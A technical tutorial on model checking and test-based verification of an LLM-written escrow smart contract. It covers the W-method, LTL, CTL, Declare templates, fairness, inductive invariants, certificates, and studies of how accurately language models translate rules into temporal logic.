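1. a sequence from a state cover, a set of sequences that between them reach every state of the specification;
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs;
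3. a sequence from a characterisation set, whose outputs tell any two states of the specification apart.

The first piece brings the machine to a known state, the second explores from there, and the third checks which state the machine ended in. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) state in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* that if an implementation with at most k extra states differs from the specification on any input sequence, at least one of these tests is guaranteed to fail.

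For the escrow, the inputs are the four calls, and the output is success or failure. The correct contract can reach six settings of its flags, but three of them behave alike because every call fails once the money has left. That leaves four states: new, paid, shipped and closed. The state cover consists of the empty sequence, `pay`, `pay ship` and `pay refund`. The single sequence `confirm refund pay` can serve as the characterisation set, because only its first call succeeds in the shipped state, only its second in the paid state, only its third in the new state, and none in the closed state.

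With no extra states allowed (k = 0), these pieces combine into 17 distinct tests. One of them, `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm`, `refund`, `pay`, catches the missing line at its fourth call. The method doesn't guarantee this at k = 0, because the faulty contract has a fifth state, reached after shipping and a refund, in which only `confirm` succeeds. The guarantee covers this fault when k is at least 1, and k = 1 takes 69 tests.

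The number of tests then grows by a factor of about four, the number of inputs, for each extra state:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Distinct tests for the escrow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 277 |
| 5 | 17,749 |
| 12 | 290,805,077 |

The last row covers every implementation that stores only the four flags, since four flags have at most sixteen settings. In general, with p possible inputs, the total length of the tests is on the order of n² · m · p^(m−n+1). Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume only a few extra states, because each added true-or-false variable can double the number of states in the implementation.

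Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state that the state cover reaches. The number of extra states can then grow exponentially with k, and they prove that the W-method's tests are still complete for this much larger fault domain. If an implementation of the escrow stores only four flags and never sets one back to false, each call that changes anything sets at least one more flag, so four calls are enough to reach any state. The suite for k = 4 has 4,437 tests, and passing them proves the same equivalence that took 291 million tests when the tester assumed only a limit on the number of states.

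This equivalence covers only the inputs and outputs in the machine. The escrow suite would miss a payment of the wrong amount unless the tester added amounts to the outputs. Real calls also carry addresses and sums of money, which the tester has to reduce to a short list of representative values. If the contract treats two values differently and the list has only one of them, the proof does not cover the other.

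### Learning the program while testing it

The W-method needs a complete specification, whereas a developer may have only a few rules such as R3. For this case Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, combined testing with model checking. They assume that the tester knows the possible inputs, can reset the system, and has an upper bound on its number of states. The system must also be deterministic, so that the same inputs always have the same result. Their method runs in a loop:

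1. A learning algorithm by Dana Angluin sends input sequences to the system and builds a hypothesis, a finite state machine that agrees with the responses so far.
2. A model checker looks for a violation of the rule in the hypothesis.
3. If it finds one, the tester runs that sequence on the real system. If the system really does break the rule, the search is over. Otherwise the hypothesis was wrong, and the algorithm uses the sequence to improve it.
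4. If the hypothesis satisfies the rule, the W-method tests whether the system matches it, allowing more and more states up to the bound. A failed test improves the hypothesis, and the loop starts again. If every test passes, the system satisfies the rule.

The bound on states even lets a test refute a liveness property. Suppose an escrow contract has at most 50 states and a function `extend` that postpones settlement. If `extend` succeeds 51 times in a row with no payout, the contract must have returned to an earlier state, so a caller could keep extending forever. Without the bound, this conclusion would not follow. A contract that stored the new settlement date would enter a new state with every extension, so 51 successes would not prove that a 52nd call would succeed.

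Peled and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can be fast in the worst case. Their example is a combination lock, a machine that reveals its fault only after one exact sequence of inputs and returns to the start after any wrong one. With p inputs and n states, a tester may have to try about p^(n−1) sequences, which is 64 million for 20 inputs and seven states. The escrow is much easier to break because a wrong call reverts and leaves earlier progress in place. Peled and colleagues regard locks as pathological and prove that in almost all randomly generated machines a fault is found quickly. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental faults, but real code isn't random, and someone hiding a back door would build something very like a lock.

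In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested black-box checking on 77 state machines that earlier researchers had learned from network protocol software and industrial controllers. The machines had 310 known violations of safety properties. Over 50 runs with different random choices, the method found 304 of them at least once and an average of 278 per run. For the 118 violations in machines that the algorithm could learn completely, checking every hypothesis during learning took on average 3% of the queries needed to learn the whole machine first. The largest machine had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to expose five violations in it.

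Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a more conventional approach that used random tests generated from the rules and a record of the sequences already tried. Of 48 easier violations, black-box checking found all, while random testing found 32 with ten times as many tests. They dropped W-method suites based on the rules from the final comparison after the suites did badly in early trials. A rule such as "a response follows only after a request" has very few states, so its state cover helps little in reaching the relevant states of a large program. With up to 200 inputs, the suites also could not have gone beyond k = 2.

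The experiment measured how quickly the method finds faults. When the method found none, Pellen and colleagues could report only a lack of evidence, because they considered a bound on the number of states too strong an assumption for real software. They left out liveness properties for the same reason.

A passed test suite can therefore be a proof, but only under an assumption about states the tester hasn't seen. The developer of an LLM-written contract doesn't have to guess how many states there are, because the source code shows what the contract stores. The escrow stores four flags for each order, which have at most sixteen settings, and there are four functions to try in each setting. A search of these 64 cases either finds the double payout or proves R3. The proof depends on whether the sixteen-state model behaves like the program that runs.

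## Writing process rules as temporal formulas

A model checker can run that search only if someone first writes R3 as a formula. Writing formulas for three escrow rules takes a few minutes. But a real process can have dozens of rules, and the people who know them rarely know temporal logic.

### Templates for common rules

Wil van der Aalst and Maja Pesic proposed a remedy for business processes. An analyst picks a pattern such as "B only after A" from a list and fills in the events, and software produces the LTL formula. The language that grew out of this idea is called Declare. Three of its templates cover the escrow:

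| Declare template | LTL formula | Escrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(`pay`, `ship`) | ¬ship W pay | R1 |
| Response(`pay`, {`confirm`, `refund`}) | G(pay → F(confirm ∨ refund)) | R2 |
| Not co-existence(`confirm`, `refund`) | F confirm → ¬F refund | R3 |

*Time to Reason* (2026) lists the same templates. The set in the second row comes from branched Declare, an extension that lets several events fill one slot. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) use it in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*.

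These formulas describe events, whereas the original R1 to R3 described flags. The proposition `pay` is true only at the step when the call happens, while the flag `paid` stays true afterwards. The two versions agree because the escrow never sets a flag back to false, but only if an event means a successful call. Anyone can attempt a `confirm` after a refund, so if failed attempts counted as events, the correct contract would break the third rule.

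Precedence is easier to read with an operator that refers to the past. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) writes it as G(b → O a), where O a ("once a") means that a has happened at some point up to now. Past operators don't let LTL express anything new, but they make some formulas shorter.

They also help to avoid mistakes, which even specialists make. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala give two formulas for their hospital rule that a doctor must not sign an empty record:

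- F prescribe → (¬sign U prescribe)
- G(sign → O prescribe)

They present the second as a more readable version of the first, but the two are not equivalent. If a doctor signs an empty record and nobody ever prescribes anything, "F prescribe" is false, so the first formula holds. The second fails, as it should. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common formulas from Specification Patterns, includes an equivalence that gives the correct version, F sign → (¬sign U prescribe), which differs from the first formula by one word.

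### Translating a DCR graph

The condition and response arrows of a DCR graph look like Declare's precedence and response, but Hildebrandt and Mukkamala point out that they coincide only while no event is excluded. The simple translations therefore come with provisos:

| DCR relation | LTL formula | Valid if |
|---|---|---|
| A →• B | ¬B W A | nothing excludes A |
| A •→ B | G(A → F B) | nothing excludes B |
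| A →% B | G(A → G ¬B) | nothing includes B again |
| A →% B, with C →+ B | G(A → (¬B W C)) | only C includes B again |
| A →% A | G(A → ¬X F A) | nothing includes A again |

The last row uses one more LTL operator, X ("next"), which refers to the following step. The formula means that A happens at most once.

The provisos matter for the escrow, whose graph has the response `pay` •→ `confirm`. The second row would turn this into G(pay → F confirm), which every refunded order violates. Since `refund` permanently excludes `confirm`, the right formula is R2, G(pay → F(confirm ∨ refund)). For an arbitrary graph, writing the rule in terms of the marking is safer: G(B is required → F(B happens ∨ B is not included)).

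Conditions can be mistranslated in a less obvious way. An analyst might forget the arrow `refund` →% `confirm` but keep `refund` →% `ship`. After `pay` and `refund`, `ship` is excluded from the process and no longer blocks `confirm`, so the graph permits a payout to the seller on a refunded order. The formula ¬confirm W ship forbids that trace. An analyst who translated the graph arrow by arrow would therefore check a stricter rule than the graph expresses, and would not discover that the graph was wrong.

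A checker can also skip the formulas and use the graph directly as a transition system. Each event is either in or out of each of three sets, so a graph with n events has at most 8^n markings. The escrow's graph could have 4,096 markings but reaches only six, one for each flag setting that the correct contract can reach. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala prefer this direct approach partly because the results then refer to the user's own diagram. In the extended graphs that Eshghie and colleagues use for smart contracts, relations can also depend on data and time, so a translation into formulas has to include the contract's variables and a clock.

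### Executions that end

Declare rules are usually defined in LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite traces. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but its traces have a last event. G φ requires φ at every step through the last, F φ requires φ by the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because nothing follows.

This changes the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite trace, G F x means that x happens infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means that the last event is x, because F x must also hold at the last step, where no later event can satisfy it. Anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another has to check which meaning applies.

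Finite traces suit business processes because people expect each execution to complete in a finite number of steps, as *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models* notes. Liveness rules are then easy to check. If an order's complete trace is `pay`, `ship`, it has broken R2, and there is no need to wait for a possible refund. A finished run of a DCR graph is accepting if no event is both required and included at the end.

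A smart contract has no last call, so a finite-trace verdict on R2 depends on when someone cuts the trace. If a customer has paid and the seller has shipped, but the customer has not confirmed by noon, the rule fails on a trace that ends at noon. It holds on a trace that ends an hour later if the customer has confirmed by then.

A contract that stays callable needs ordinary LTL on infinite traces, together with the fairness assumption about `refund`. Treating each order as its own finite process, which ends when the money leaves the contract, would make R2 hold by definition. An order whose money gets stuck never ends, so it would never count as a complete trace, even though R2 is meant to rule out such orders.

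### Checking the process model itself

Analysts can run a model checker on a process diagram before anyone writes code. They usually start by converting the diagram into a Petri net. Each task becomes a transition, which takes a token from each of its input places and puts one in each of its output places. Where the diagram offers a choice, two transitions compete for the same token. Where it splits into parallel branches, one transition puts a token in each branch. This conversion does not work for every BPMN diagram, so *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool that works on BPMN directly.

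A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, in which everything else lies on a path between the two. It is sound if it meets three conditions:

- Option to complete: from every marking the process can reach, it can still reach its end.
- Proper completion: when a token arrives at the end place, no other tokens remain.
- No dead transitions: every task can happen in at least one execution.

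A common way to break the first condition is to split the flow with a gateway that chooses one branch and join it with a gateway that waits for both. The second token never arrives, so the process gets stuck.

These checks are fast on real diagrams. *Analysis on demand instantaneous soundness checking of industrial business process models* compares three techniques, including the general Petri net model checker LoLA, on 735 models from financial services, telecommunications and other industries, and finds that a check takes a few milliseconds. Kräuter and colleagues tried their own tool on eight realistic models with 39 to 5,356 states. Checking each model took between 1 and 10 milliseconds, and two had faults. One of these, a process for dispatching goods, split the work into parallel branches and never synchronised them.

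Most industrial diagrams are small. Kräuter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3% had more than 1,000 states. *IBMB2S565S3960* (Lohmann, 2013) describes an exception, the largest of 1,386 Petri nets derived from IBM's process models. It has 273 places, 179 transitions and about 1.55 × 10^16 reachable markings, far too many to visit one by one.

Soundness constrains the shape of a process, whatever its purpose. A diagram with the four tasks `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm` in a straight line is sound, yet a process that follows it pays out twice on every order. *A higher-order transformation approach to the formalization and analysis of BPMN* (2023) separates general properties, which apply to every diagram, from custom properties for a particular one. Compliance rules are custom properties. For example, a bank might require a second employee to approve a loan before anyone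 pays it out, and an analyst has to write that rule separately, for instance as a precedence template.

Even a diagram that is sound and obeys every compliance rule gives no assurance about code written from it. The escrow diagram is sound and satisfies R1, R2 and R3, but the LLM's contract, which was supposed to implement it, breaks R3. Checking the diagram could not have found the line missing from the contract, because that check does not cover the contract's code.

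What can carry over to the code is the set of rules. Barbaro and colleagues prove that three Declare templates are enough to reproduce the exact behaviour of any sound workflow net that never has more than one token in a place. The escrow diagram has two refund tasks, so let `return` stand for a refund after shipping and `refund` for one before it. The diagram then becomes four constraints:

- `pay` happens at most once.
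- The last event is `confirm`, `refund` or `return`.
- Each `ship` or `refund` needs an earlier `pay`, with no other `ship` or `refund` in between.
- Each `confirm` or `return` needs an earlier `ship`, with no other `confirm` or `return` in between.

The faulty contract's trace (`pay`, `ship`, `return`, `confirm`) breaks the last constraint because `return` has already used up the only `ship`. Constraints derived this way also forbid anything the flowchart rules out by accident, such as the doctor writing a second prescription before signing.

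### What remains possible

LTL cannot express the option to complete, which is a different kind of property from R1, R2 and R3. It requires only that ending stays possible, not that the process ends. A seller might want the same kind of property from an escrow, so that release of the money remains possible as long as nobody has refunded the order.

To see why, imagine two contracts, each with an order that is paid and shipped. In contract A, the buyer can call `confirm` to release the payment, or someone can keep calling `extend` to postpone settlement. In contract B, `confirm` always reverts, so only `extend` works. Every execution of B is also an execution of A in which the buyer never confirms. An LTL formula is true of a contract when it holds on every execution, so any formula that is true of A is also true of B. No LTL formula can therefore be true of exactly those contracts in which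 release remains possible, because it would have to be true of A and false of B.

Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the difference because it refers to the tree of possible futures from each state. It puts one of two letters in front of each temporal operator: A for "on every future" and E for "on some future". Three combinations are enough here:

| CTL formula | Meaning | Correct escrow |
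|---|---|---|
| AG EF released | In every reachable state, some future reaches `released` | false |
| AG(¬refunded → EF released) | Release remains possible until a refund | true |
| AG EF(released ∨ refunded) | The money can always still leave the contract | true |

The first formula is the standard form of a possibility property. Lohmann states the soundness check for IBM's nets the same way, as AG EF sink, where "sink" is the end place. The first formula is too strong for the escrow, because a refunded order should never reach `released`. The third formula, the possibility version of R2, needs no fairness assumption because it requires only that a refund or release be available, whether or not anyone ever calls it.

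CTL can't replace LTL because it can't express some LTL formulas, such as `F G closed`, which requires every execution to reach a point after which `closed` stays true. Also, "possible" in CTL means possible if all the callers cooperate. In Vyper's escrow, the payout remains possible after every purchase, but only the buyer can trigger it. A rule about what the seller can force would need a different logic.

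### How well language models translate rules

Developers who don't want to learn either logic can ask an LLM to translate their rules. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this task, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used 306 sentences from a benchmark of deliberately tricky cases and 141 from textbooks, each with a known LTL formula. Every prompt included a list matching phrases to symbols so that answers would use the same names as the reference. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the answer and the reference implied each other.

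Averaged over all models and prompts, 24.4% of the answers were equivalent to the reference. The wording of the task made a large difference. When the models had to build the formula from Python objects, with one constructor for each operator, the strongest ones got more than 61% right. Typical errors were giving temporal operators the wrong scope and confusing G with F.

If a formula is too strong, the checker reports false violations, which somebody investigates, but if it is too weak, faulty code passes unnoticed. The reference implied the answer in 34.5% of cases, and the answer implied the reference in 31.5%. Subtracting the equivalent answers leaves about 10% that were strictly too weak and 7% that were strictly too strong. By Danso and colleagues' own definitions, these figures show a slight tendency to under-specify, although they interpret them as a tendency to over-specify.

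Danso and colleagues also gave 56 security requirements, on matters such as logins and access control, to the newer Claude 4.5. At best, 59% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference formulas, when it was given the symbols and one round of self-correction. That appears to be 19 of 32, because they left out answers that NuSMV couldn't compare with the reference. If those count as failures, the rate is 34%. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the best models now make them.

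Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, worked with small open models that a company can run on its own machines. Their tool blocks any output that breaks LTL's grammar, retrieves similar solved examples for the prompt, and returns parser errors to the model. They measured its effect on 70 requirements:

| Model | Valid syntax, model alone | Correct meaning, model alone | Valid syntax, with the tool | Correct meaning, with the tool |
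|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 68.5% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4% | 31.4% | 92.8% | 64.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 47.1% | 24.2% | 91.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 40.0% |

The retrieved examples account for much of the gain in getting the meaning right. On a separate set of 36 hard sentences, the tool with Qwen2.5-14B got 75% right when its store of examples contained close matches to the test sentences, and 50% when it didn't. Some of the errors without close matches were reasonable readings of ambiguous English, and when Andresel and colleagues accepted those, the score rose from 50% to 64%. Even "every request is followed by a grant" has several readings, since the grant could come in the same step, in the next one, or at any later time.

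Without LTLGuard, Qwen2.5-14B translated "every order is eventually shipped" as G F shipped. For a flag that never goes back to false, this is the same as F shipped, so it requires every order to ship, including unpaid orders. A checker would reject the correct escrow, and the developer would soon find the mistake. LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. This exposes some translation errors but misses wrong formulas that cause no contradiction.

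In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had the LLM write the model as well as the rule. It translated a plan described in English into a Kripke structure (a transition system with each state labelled by the facts true in it) and an LTL formula that holds if the goal is eventually reached. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. With GPT-5, the verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, excluding the 6.9% of cases with no usable verdict. GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it classified the plans directly.

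On these short plans, the formal route was somewhat less accurate, but it lets a person inspect the model and the formula. This matters because several of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully capturing the plan. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, likewise found across 34 studies that LLMs generally write valid formal notation but struggle to give it the right meaning.

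### A response rule written as precedence

Suppose a developer asks for R2 in the words "payment must be followed by release or refund". The intended formula is a response:

G(paid → F(released ∨ refunded))

An LLM could plausibly return a precedence rule instead:

¬(released ∨ refunded) W paid

Both formulas are valid LTL, both connect payment with settlement, and the correct escrow satisfies both under the usual fairness assumption. They differ on what can go wrong. In the table, each order stops after the calls shown:

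| Calls on one order | Response (intended) | Precedence (mistranslated) |
|---|---|---|
| none | holds | holds |
| `pay`, `refund` | holds | holds |
| `pay`, `ship` | fails | holds |
| `refund` | holds | fails |

The mistake in the third row is the harmful one because it turns a liveness property into a safety property, so the checker can't detect stuck payments. If a contract's `refund` and `confirm` functions always reverted, every payment would be stuck forever, and the mistranslated rule would still hold.

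Someone who doesn't read LTL may not notice this by rereading the formula, but would see it in the table's third row. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMon, that generates several interpretations of a requirement and shows the user traces on which they differ. For the escrow, the developer would only have to say whether an order may stop after `pay` and `ship` with the money still in the contract. Answering "no" would rule out the precedence formula, but it can't reveal a rule the developer never thought of.

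## How a model checker reaches a verdict

Once a developer has a transition system and a formula, a program can check whether the system satisfies the formula. The escrow is small enough to check by hand. Its model consists of the four flags and the four functions, and each call either succeeds and sets a flag or reverts and changes nothing.

### Searching every reachable state

R3 requires that the money is never both released and refunded. To check a safety property like this one, a model checker looks for a reachable state that breaks it:

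1. Start a list with the initial state.
2. Take the earliest unprocessed state on the list. If it breaks the property, stop and report the calls that led there.
3. Otherwise, try every function from that state. Add each new state to the end of the list, with a note of the call that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If every state on the list has been through them without a violation, the property holds.

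For the faulty contract, the reachable states are:

| State | Flags set | Calls that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | `pay` → 1 |
| 1 | paid | `ship` → 2, `refund` → 3 |
| 2 | paid, shipped | `refund` → 4, `confirm` → 5 |
| 3 | paid, refunded | none |
| 4 | paid, shipped, refunded | `confirm` → 6 |
| 5 | paid, shipped, released | none |
| 6 | paid, shipped, refunded, released | none |

The other nine of the sixteen flag settings can't occur. State 6 breaks R3. Following the notes back from state 6 through states 4, 2 and 1 to the start gives the counterexample `pay`, `ship`, `refund`, `confirm`. The search reaches states in order of their distance from the start, so no shorter counterexample exists.

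Restoring the line `require(!refunded)` removes the `confirm` transition from state 4. No other transition leads to state 6, so it can no longer be reached. The search of the corrected contract tries 24 calls (four functions in each of six states), of which five succeed, and finds no state with both flags set.

Those 24 calls are enough to cover traces of every length. The contract starts in state 0, and in the search every call from one of the six listed states either changed nothing or led to another listed state. The contract is therefore still in one of those six states after the first call, and after every later one. No sample of traces gives this guarantee unless the tester also makes an assumption about hidden states, as the W-method does.

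R1 forbids shipping before payment. In the escrow, the checker can test this rule by looking at individual states, because `paid` stays true once set and a violation would therefore produce a state with `shipped` but not `paid`. The table has no such state. For rules about order that can't be checked from individual states, the checker runs a small automaton alongside the system to record the relevant events. It still only has to look for a reachable bad state, because every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite trace.

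### Searching for endless violations

R2 requires every payment to be followed by a release or refund, and only an infinite execution can violate it. The model must therefore allow an order to stall. An order can stall even when calls are still possible, so every state gets an extra idle step that leads back to itself.

The standard method for LTL has four steps:

1. Negate the formula.
2. Turn the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite executions and here accepts exactly those that break the rule.
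3. Combine the automaton with the system into a product, in which both move together.
4. Search the product for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. Such a cycle is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

Write "settled" for "released or refunded". R2 is then G(paid → F settled), and its negation is F(paid ∧ G ¬settled): at some point the order is paid and from then on the money never moves. The automaton for this needs two states, `start` and `stuck`:

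| Automaton state | Contract state it can read | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | any | `start` |
| `start` | paid and not settled | `stuck` |
| `stuck` (accepting) | not settled | `stuck` |

A Büchi automaton accepts an execution if it can read all of it while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. When this one reads a paid, unsettled order, it can stay in `start` or move to `stuck`. Moving to `stuck` represents the case where the money never moves again. If the money does move, `stuck` has no next state and that attempt fails, but an attempt that stayed in `start` can continue.

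For some properties, no Büchi automaton can avoid this kind of guessing. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* proves this for the property "from some point on, p always holds". If a Büchi automaton without choices recognised this property, we could build an execution by keeping p true until the automaton reached an accepting state, making p false for one step, and repeating this forever. The automaton would pass through accepting states infinitely often and so accept the execution, even though p keeps failing.

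Each state of the product is a pair of a contract state and an automaton state. For the corrected contract, eight pairs are reachable: all six contract states with `start`, and states 1 and 2 with `stuck`. In states 3, 4 and 5 the order is settled, so the automaton can't be in `stuck`.

Each of the two pairs with `stuck` has an idle step back to itself, which forms an accepting cycle, so R2 fails even for the corrected contract. In one counterexample, `pay` is followed by idle steps forever. In the other, the seller ships and then nobody calls the contract again.

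Both counterexamples are lassos, finite paths that lead into a cycle. Vardi shows that looking for lassos is enough. The product has finitely many states, so an execution that passes through accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the steps between those visits can repeat forever. A model checker can therefore refute a liveness property, although no finite trace can. It has the complete state, so when a state recurs, the same steps are possible again.

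Finding such a cycle takes time proportional to the size of the product. The LTL model checker SPIN uses a nested depth-first search, in which one search finds accepting states and a second looks for a path from each one back to itself. Gaiser and Schwoon (2009), in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*, found an alternative that was about 33% faster on average. These algorithms can build the product as they go, so they may find a violation before building all of it.

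The automaton can have exponentially many states in the length of the formula. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi report in *Verification* that this rarely happens in practice, and that the real difficulty is the size of the system, which is usually far larger than the formula. Negating the formula first also saves work, because building an automaton for R2 and then complementing it would give the same result but, in the worst case, add a second exponential blowup.

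### Labelling states for CTL

Checking a CTL formula needs no automaton. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, outline the usual algorithm, which starts with the innermost part of a formula and labels the states where each part holds. For AG EF(released ∨ refunded), it first labels the settled states 3, 4 and 5. It then labels every state that has a step to a labelled one and repeats this until nothing changes, which adds states 1 and 2, then 0. Every reachable state now has the label, so the formula holds and the money can always still leave the contract. For AG EF released, the same procedure labels states 5, 2, 1 and 0 but not the refunded states 3 and 4, so that formula fails. For a formula such as EG φ ("on some future, φ always holds"), the algorithm starts with all states where φ holds and repeatedly removes those that have no step to a remaining one.

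### Fairness when the callers are free agents

R2 fails only because everyone may stop calling. The first section proposed a fairness assumption to exclude this: a refund that stays available will eventually happen. In LTL this is

F G(`refund` is available) → G F(`refund` happens)

To apply the assumption, the checker ignores any cycle on which `refund` is always available but never happens. Both accepting cycles are like this, because `refund` is available in states 1 and 2 and an idle step doesn't call it. There are no other accepting cycles, so R2 holds under the assumption.

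This form of the assumption is called weak fairness, or justice. It would be too weak if the contract's owner could keep pausing and resuming refunds, because the refund would never stay available. Strong fairness covers that case by assuming that a step that becomes available again and again will eventually happen.

In a contract this small, assuming that a refund can't stay available forever is almost the same as assuming R2, because a refund is available exactly while an order is paid and unsettled. The checker verifies that `refund` is available in every such state. If an LLM had added `require(!shipped)` to `refund`, no refund would be available in state 2, so the assumption would no longer rule out the idle cycle there, and R2 would fail.

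An operating system's scheduler decides which program runs next, and engineers can build it to give every program a turn, but nobody schedules the callers of a contract. *A Concurrent Perspective on Smart Contracts* (2017) interprets liveness in this setting as every party having a proper incentive to act, and notes that this can be restated as a fair scheduler. The fairness assumption is then a claim about people's incentives, which the checker accepts without verifying. The claim is reasonable for a buyer who wants the money back, but less so for one who has lost the key to their account or whose refund is worth less than the fee for requesting it.

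*Solvent* (2024) gives the example of a crowdfunding contract that must return donations if it misses its target. The corresponding fairness assumption is that the donor performs the withdrawal. *Solvent* also assumes that the recipient doesn't reject the transfer, since a recipient that is itself a contract can do so.

The same assumption is implicit in the escrow model, where `refund` always succeeds when the flags allow it. If the buyer's address rejected every payment, each refund would revert, and an order could stay stuck even though the checker had proved R2. The proof of R3 would still hold, because failed transfers only remove traces that the model includes, and none of the model's traces breaks R3.

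Checking what a single party can force requires fewer assumptions about other people. *Constructing Trustworthy Smart Contracts* (2024) treats the contract as a game in which one player must have a winning strategy from every reachable state, whatever the others do. If the escrow lets the buyer call `refund`, that one call is the buyer's winning strategy. The seller can only call `ship` before it, and `refund` still works after that. This still assumes that the buyer acts, the blockchain eventually processes the call, and the transfer goes through.

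Assumptions like these make liveness harder to verify than safety in other blockchain software too. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026) surveys proofs about consensus protocols, which networked computers use to agree on a shared record. It finds liveness proofs substantially less common than safety proofs, mainly because liveness depends on timeouts, message delivery and scheduler fairness.

### Inductive invariants

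A checker can also prove a safety property for traces of every length without listing the reachable states. It needs an inductive invariant, a statement about states that passes three checks:

- Initiation: the statement is true in the initial state.
- Consecution: if it is true before a step, it is true afterwards.
- Consistency: wherever it is true, the property holds.

For the corrected escrow, R3's condition, ¬(released ∧ refunded), is itself an inductive invariant. It is true at the start, when no flag is set. `pay` and `ship` change neither flag. `refund` sets `refunded` only if `released` is false, and `confirm` sets `released` only if `refunded` is false. The argument fails for the faulty contract because its `confirm` is missing the line that checks `refunded`.

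This proof that no order is both released and refunded also covers any number of orders, because each call changes the flags of only one order. A plain search of ten orders with six states each would have to visit all 6^10 combinations, about 60 million.

Many true properties are not inductive. For example, the escrow never releases money for an unpaid order, so "released → paid" is true in every reachable state. But the property fails the consecution check, which considers every state where it is true, including unreachable ones. In an unreachable state where only `shipped` is set, the property is true, but `confirm` would succeed and make it false.

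The remedy is to strengthen the statement until it excludes such states. Here, adding "shipped → paid" makes the two statements together pass all three checks. On larger systems, finding the right addition is the hard part. A failed consecution check may therefore mean only that the invariant is too weak, whereas a counterexample from the search is always a real execution of the model.

The two routes are closely related, since the search also produces an inductive invariant. That invariant is "the contract is in one of these six states", which is true at the start and stays true after every call.

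### What "proved" means

When a model checker reports that a property holds, it has established that every execution of the model that meets the stated assumptions satisfies the formula. The value of the result depends on four things:

- **The model.** The proof is about four flags and four functions. If the deployed contract also has an emergency withdrawal function that the model omits, the proof doesn't cover it.
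- **The property.** R3 excludes only what its formula excludes. If the LLM had left out `require(!released)` instead, the buyer could call `confirm` repeatedly, and the contract would pay the seller the price each time. R3 would still hold, because the `released` flag doesn't count payments.
- **The assumptions.** R2 holds only if available refunds eventually happen. R3 needs no fairness assumption, but it does need every order to start with all four flags false.
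- **The checker.** A bug in the model checker, or in a program it relies on, can produce a wrong verdict.

The developer who restored the missing line can therefore conclude that, in the model, no sequence of calls of any length both releases and refunds an order.

### Checking the checker

A developer can test a counterexample by making the four calls on a copy of the contract. If the copy pays out twice, the fault is real, even if the model checker has bugs. When the model checker reports that a property holds, the developer has no such sequence of calls to try, so some model checkers also produce a certificate, a record that a separate and usually simpler program can use to recheck the result.

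For a safety property, the certificate can be an inductive invariant. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) describes a program that turns the three checks into three logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which determines whether a formula can be true. Finding an invariant may take hours, but rechecking it doesn't require repeating the search. Software verifiers use the same idea. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes correctness witnesses, which typically record the invariants that a verifier found, and violation witnesses, which record a path that breaks the property.

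The hardware model checking competition (HWMCC) made certificates mandatory in 2024 and required them again in 2025 for circuits described bit by bit. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues measured how much time this added for the nine 2024 entrants on 319 circuits in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025). The winner, ric3, solved 248 of the circuits, and checking its certificates and counterexamples added 34% to its total time. For the other entrants, the increase ranged from 2% to 66%. Even with this time included, ric3 did better than a leading model checker that produces no certificates. Entrants also reported that writing a correct model checker took much more effort than adding certificates.

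The 2024 certificate format did not cover liveness, for which an invariant alone isn't enough. In *Certifying rlive*, Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) had the model checker nuXmv produce liveness proofs and rechecked them with PVS, a general theorem prover.

Certificates can also become too long to check. Czerner and colleagues' model checker, iSMC, replaces the fixed certificate with an exchange of queries and answers. It handles any CTL formula with justice assumptions. iSMC encodes its calculation as polynomials, and a separate verifier requests their values at random points. In experiments, the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, even though the model checker could run for up to 15 minutes. However, iSMC took on average almost six times as long as NuSMV to find the answer.

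The programs that check certificates can also have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in five solvers and three proof checkers that could make a false claim look proved. One of these checkers accepted a final proof step with no justification. Another read 010 as 8, and so found a contradiction in a formula that had none. Philipp had AI agents write new certificate checkers and machine-checked proofs that the new checkers are correct, and counts a solver's answer only if such a checker accepts its certificate.

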